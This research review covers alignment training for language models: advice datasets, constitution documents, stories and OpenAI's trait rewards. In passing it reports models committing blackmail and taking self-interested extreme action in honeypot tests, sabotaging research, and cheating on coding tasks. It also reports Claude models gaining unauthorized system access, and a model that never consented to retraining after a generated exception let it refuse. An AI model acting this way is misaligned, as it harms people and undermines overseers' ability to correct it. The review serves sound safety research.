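The best dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or weakening oversight. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid explains that defensive measures affecting more than 10 percent of network capacity need manual approval. The operator introduced this rule after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the delay, and the architect asks how far to raise the threshold. Claude declines to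 pick a number because the decision also belongs to the operations team, the company's leadership and perhaps regulators. It suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse and looking for ways to speed up approval.

Training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced harmful actions as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the honeypot tests. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in an older version of the automated assessment, ahead of models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. That assessment is better evidence of broad improvement than the honeypot tests, since training on test-like scenarios gave no special advantage in it.

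Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and the model almost never committed blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, whose training did not include those scenarios. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

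### Six steps from the constitution to an example

The advice dataset is a translation from rules to examples, and Kutasov and colleagues describe how they made it:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
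4. Have Claude review and improve the draft, for example by removing details that a real user would leave out.
5. Generate a response, using a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to match that section as closely as possible.

Sonnet 4 did this work because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior that the researchers wanted to remove.

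The table shows how often Sonnet 4 took harmful actions after training on each dataset, including versions of the advice data that skipped a step:

| Training data | Average rate on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| No added data | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, selected by outcome | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasons, 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasons, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
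| Advice, all six steps | about 1% |
| Advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice without step 6 | 19% |

Skipping the step that improves the user's message made no clear difference, since 2 percent is within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite removed nearly all the benefit. Without that rewrite, the advice data did slightly worse than the test-like scenarios selected by outcome.

When the advice and test-like responses both relied on temporary instructions alone, the test-like scenarios led to a rate of about 3 percent and the advice to 19 percent. The instructions and amounts of text differed, so this does not prove that test-like scenarios are better. But much of the advantage of advice may come from careful rewriting, which might have improved the test-like responses too. Token counts also leave out the work of checking and rewriting each conversation.

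The researchers chose the advice data with the problem in mind. Before generating it, they gave Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action in its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The conversations look nothing like the blackmail scenario, but they are about some of the same principles.

The final rewrite depends on how Claude reads the constitution. Different models often disagree about what a written principle requires, and a second instance of the same model may share the first one's misreading. The rewrite can therefore make the examples more consistent with one interpretation of the rules without showing that Anthropic intended that interpretation.

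### The constitution as documents

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar role as an agent, the model may have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it based on its pretraining text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AI. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, apparently because its safety training applied more strongly to the Claude character than to AI systems in general.

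If pretraining created these expectations, more text of the same kind might change them. The researchers first trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AI systems that act in line with the constitution. This significantly reduced the rate of harmful actions, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other honeypots.

A larger dataset used documents about the constitution itself. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote several documents for each subtype. Another instance of Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution better, and a final step scored them and removed the weak ones. Some documents were deliberately neutral or critical in tone. The most effective ones either resembled ordinary internet text or discussed the constitution openly,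 as a student might write about a country's constitution.

Training on a mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. A large dataset with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65 to 19 percent. The rate was still falling at the largest dataset sizes, around 350 million tokens, so more text would probably lower it further.

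In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other harmful actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories describe an AI character's thoughts as it handles difficult conversations calmly, sets boundaries or deals with self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological content matters, and any stories about kind and ethical AI might work just as well.

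A model that writes training documents can mistranslate the specification. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. The instructions Opus 5.5 wrote for generating the documents included an exception nobody had requested, which allowed a model to refuse to carry out "with its own hands" a change it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it received, although the same technique taught other unusual beliefs. This is one anecdote, and the exception may not have caused the failure, but the case shows why developers should check generated text against the original specification, especially for plausible exceptions that the model has added.

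### Documents and chats with the same content

One experiment compared training on documents with training on chats that had nearly the same content. Claude wrote a question for each document in each set, and the lightly rephrased document served as the answer. The researchers then trained separate models on the documents and on the resulting chats.

Models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on chats. Documents had only a slight advantage on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn most of their knowledge from documents, whereas chats mainly teach them how to use it. Training a model on chats full of unfamiliar information might therefore teach it to make things up when asked about the topic.

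These results concern how well a model knows a specification. They do not show that documents are better at changing the model's behavior, which the advice dataset was meant to do.

### Reciting and acting

A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared many experimental models' scores on factual questions about the constitution, open-ended questions about the model's own values, and the blackmail scenario. Models that remembered the constitution better tended to give answers closer to it and to commit blackmail less often. The constitution does not mention the blackmail scenario, so a model could not pass that test by reciting a passage. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalized the content.

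The correlation is encouraging but not conclusive, because the models had trained on different amounts of text. More documents might improve recall and separately make the model's picture of AI more positive. Both scores would then rise even if remembering the rules did nothing to prevent blackmail. The smaller datasets also contained somewhat different documents from the larger ones.

Other results show that a model can know what the constitution says without behaving accordingly. Reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution but not answers to the open-ended questions. The trained models also answered differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues think this means the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. Adding high-quality demonstrations did not close this gap, which also appeared in Opus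 4.5.

To test whether the benefits last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and gave each further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness:

| Version | Constitutional documents | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic |
| 2 | Yes | Generic |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behavior |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values |

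The documents and the better demonstrations kept their advantage through reinforcement learning, but in the voyage experiment by Baines and colleagues, reinforcement learning removed most of the documents' effect. The rewarded choices in that experiment were consistent with two different motives, while Claude's harmlessness training reinforced the same kind of behavior as the constitution.

No version of the model was trained on the high-quality demonstrations without the documents, so the results do not show how much the demonstrations would have achieved alone, or whether the documents changed what the model learned from them.

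### Rewards for beneficial behavior

OpenAI has had success with a different approach. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues start from 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model uses a description of a trait and one of 12 domains, such as law or engineering, to write a realistic conversation. Each conversation comes with criteria for a good response. In one, 50 minutes before an important visit, a manager wants to change the firmware of 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter. The criteria favor a solution that leaves the firmware alone or, failing that, an update to a few robots with clear conditions for stopping.

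During training, the model writes its own responses, without example answers to copy, and receives higher rewards for those that meet the criteria. These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model used the same amount of computation on the standard mixture alone.

The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 outside tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It showed a statistically significant improvement on 30 tests and a significant decline on three. In another run, where the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40 percent.

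To separate the effect of the examples from that of the rules used to judge them, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the original rewards produced significant improvements on seven. The improvement therefore required the rules as well as the examples. Similarly, comparing Claude's advice data with the written rules in the final rewrite accounted for most of the improvement.

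Part of the improvement came with more refusals (including partial ones), which rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats. When Jagadeesh and colleagues considered only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Sixteen of the outside tests used data from real conversations with OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points, which implies an average improvement of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. The benefit therefore extends to realistic requests, although artificial tests may exaggerate it.

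The trained model was also less affected by instructions to act like a bad medical adviser, which lowered its score on five health tests from 0.455 to 0.336, compared with a drop from 0.395 to 0.144 for the baseline. It was also more resistant to later training on bad medical advice than a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. This second comparison cannot show whether the traits were responsible, since any reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

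### How far the training generalizes

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team now gives more attention to how models generalize and to problems that already affect safety work.

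This assessment is compatible with the successful experiments. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and report that doing so was one of the most important parts of their work. The advice dataset was the best of them, while training on the first 10,000 transcripts barely carried over even to similar scenarios. Choosing datasets by their honeypot scores makes those scores somewhat optimistic, even if no honeypot appears in the training data. The broader audit reduces but does not remove this concern.

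A model's success on one alignment test is weak evidence that it will succeed on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many such tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation of 0.107, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned a specification therefore needs to test many behaviors.

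Some fixes carry over to new tests of the same problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method targeted a known failure with public tests, whereas character training is supposed to work in situations nobody has anticipated.

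Anthropic has used the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Opus 4.5, which took no harmful actions in the honeypots. But models that pass the blackmail test can evidently still put a task ahead of the harm it causes. In mid-2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, for which evaluators had deliberately removed some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

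### Why the results do not rank rules and examples

It would be tempting to compare the best result for examples with the best result for documents:

| | Advice to users | Documents and stories |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Base model with brief chat training |
| Measure | Average of three honeypots | Blackmail only |
| Rate before | 22% | 65% |
| Rate after | About 1% | 19% |
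| Amount of text | 3 million tokens | Over 300 million tokens in a similar dataset |

Training on the advice looks far more efficient, but it started from a model that had already gone through Anthropic's full training, whereas training on the documents had to change the expectations of a base model that had learned only the basics of conversation. The tests also differed, so a reduction from 65 to 19 percent on one can't be converted into a reduction on the other.

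The quality of the training data may matter more than whether it consists of examples or documents. One rewriting step improved the advice data so much that a careful set of either could easily outperform a careless set of the other. Small differences in format also had an effect. When Kutasov and colleagues added unused tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of their reinforcement learning tasks, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though the users' requests were the same.

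The two datasets also overlap in content. The advice conversations explain principles from the constitution, and the stories show characters acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues have the impression that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone and that combining the two works best. One could measure how much each contributes by training three copies of the same model on equal amounts of text about the same sections of the constitution, with the same reviewer. One copy would receive only examples, another only explanations, and the third a mixture.
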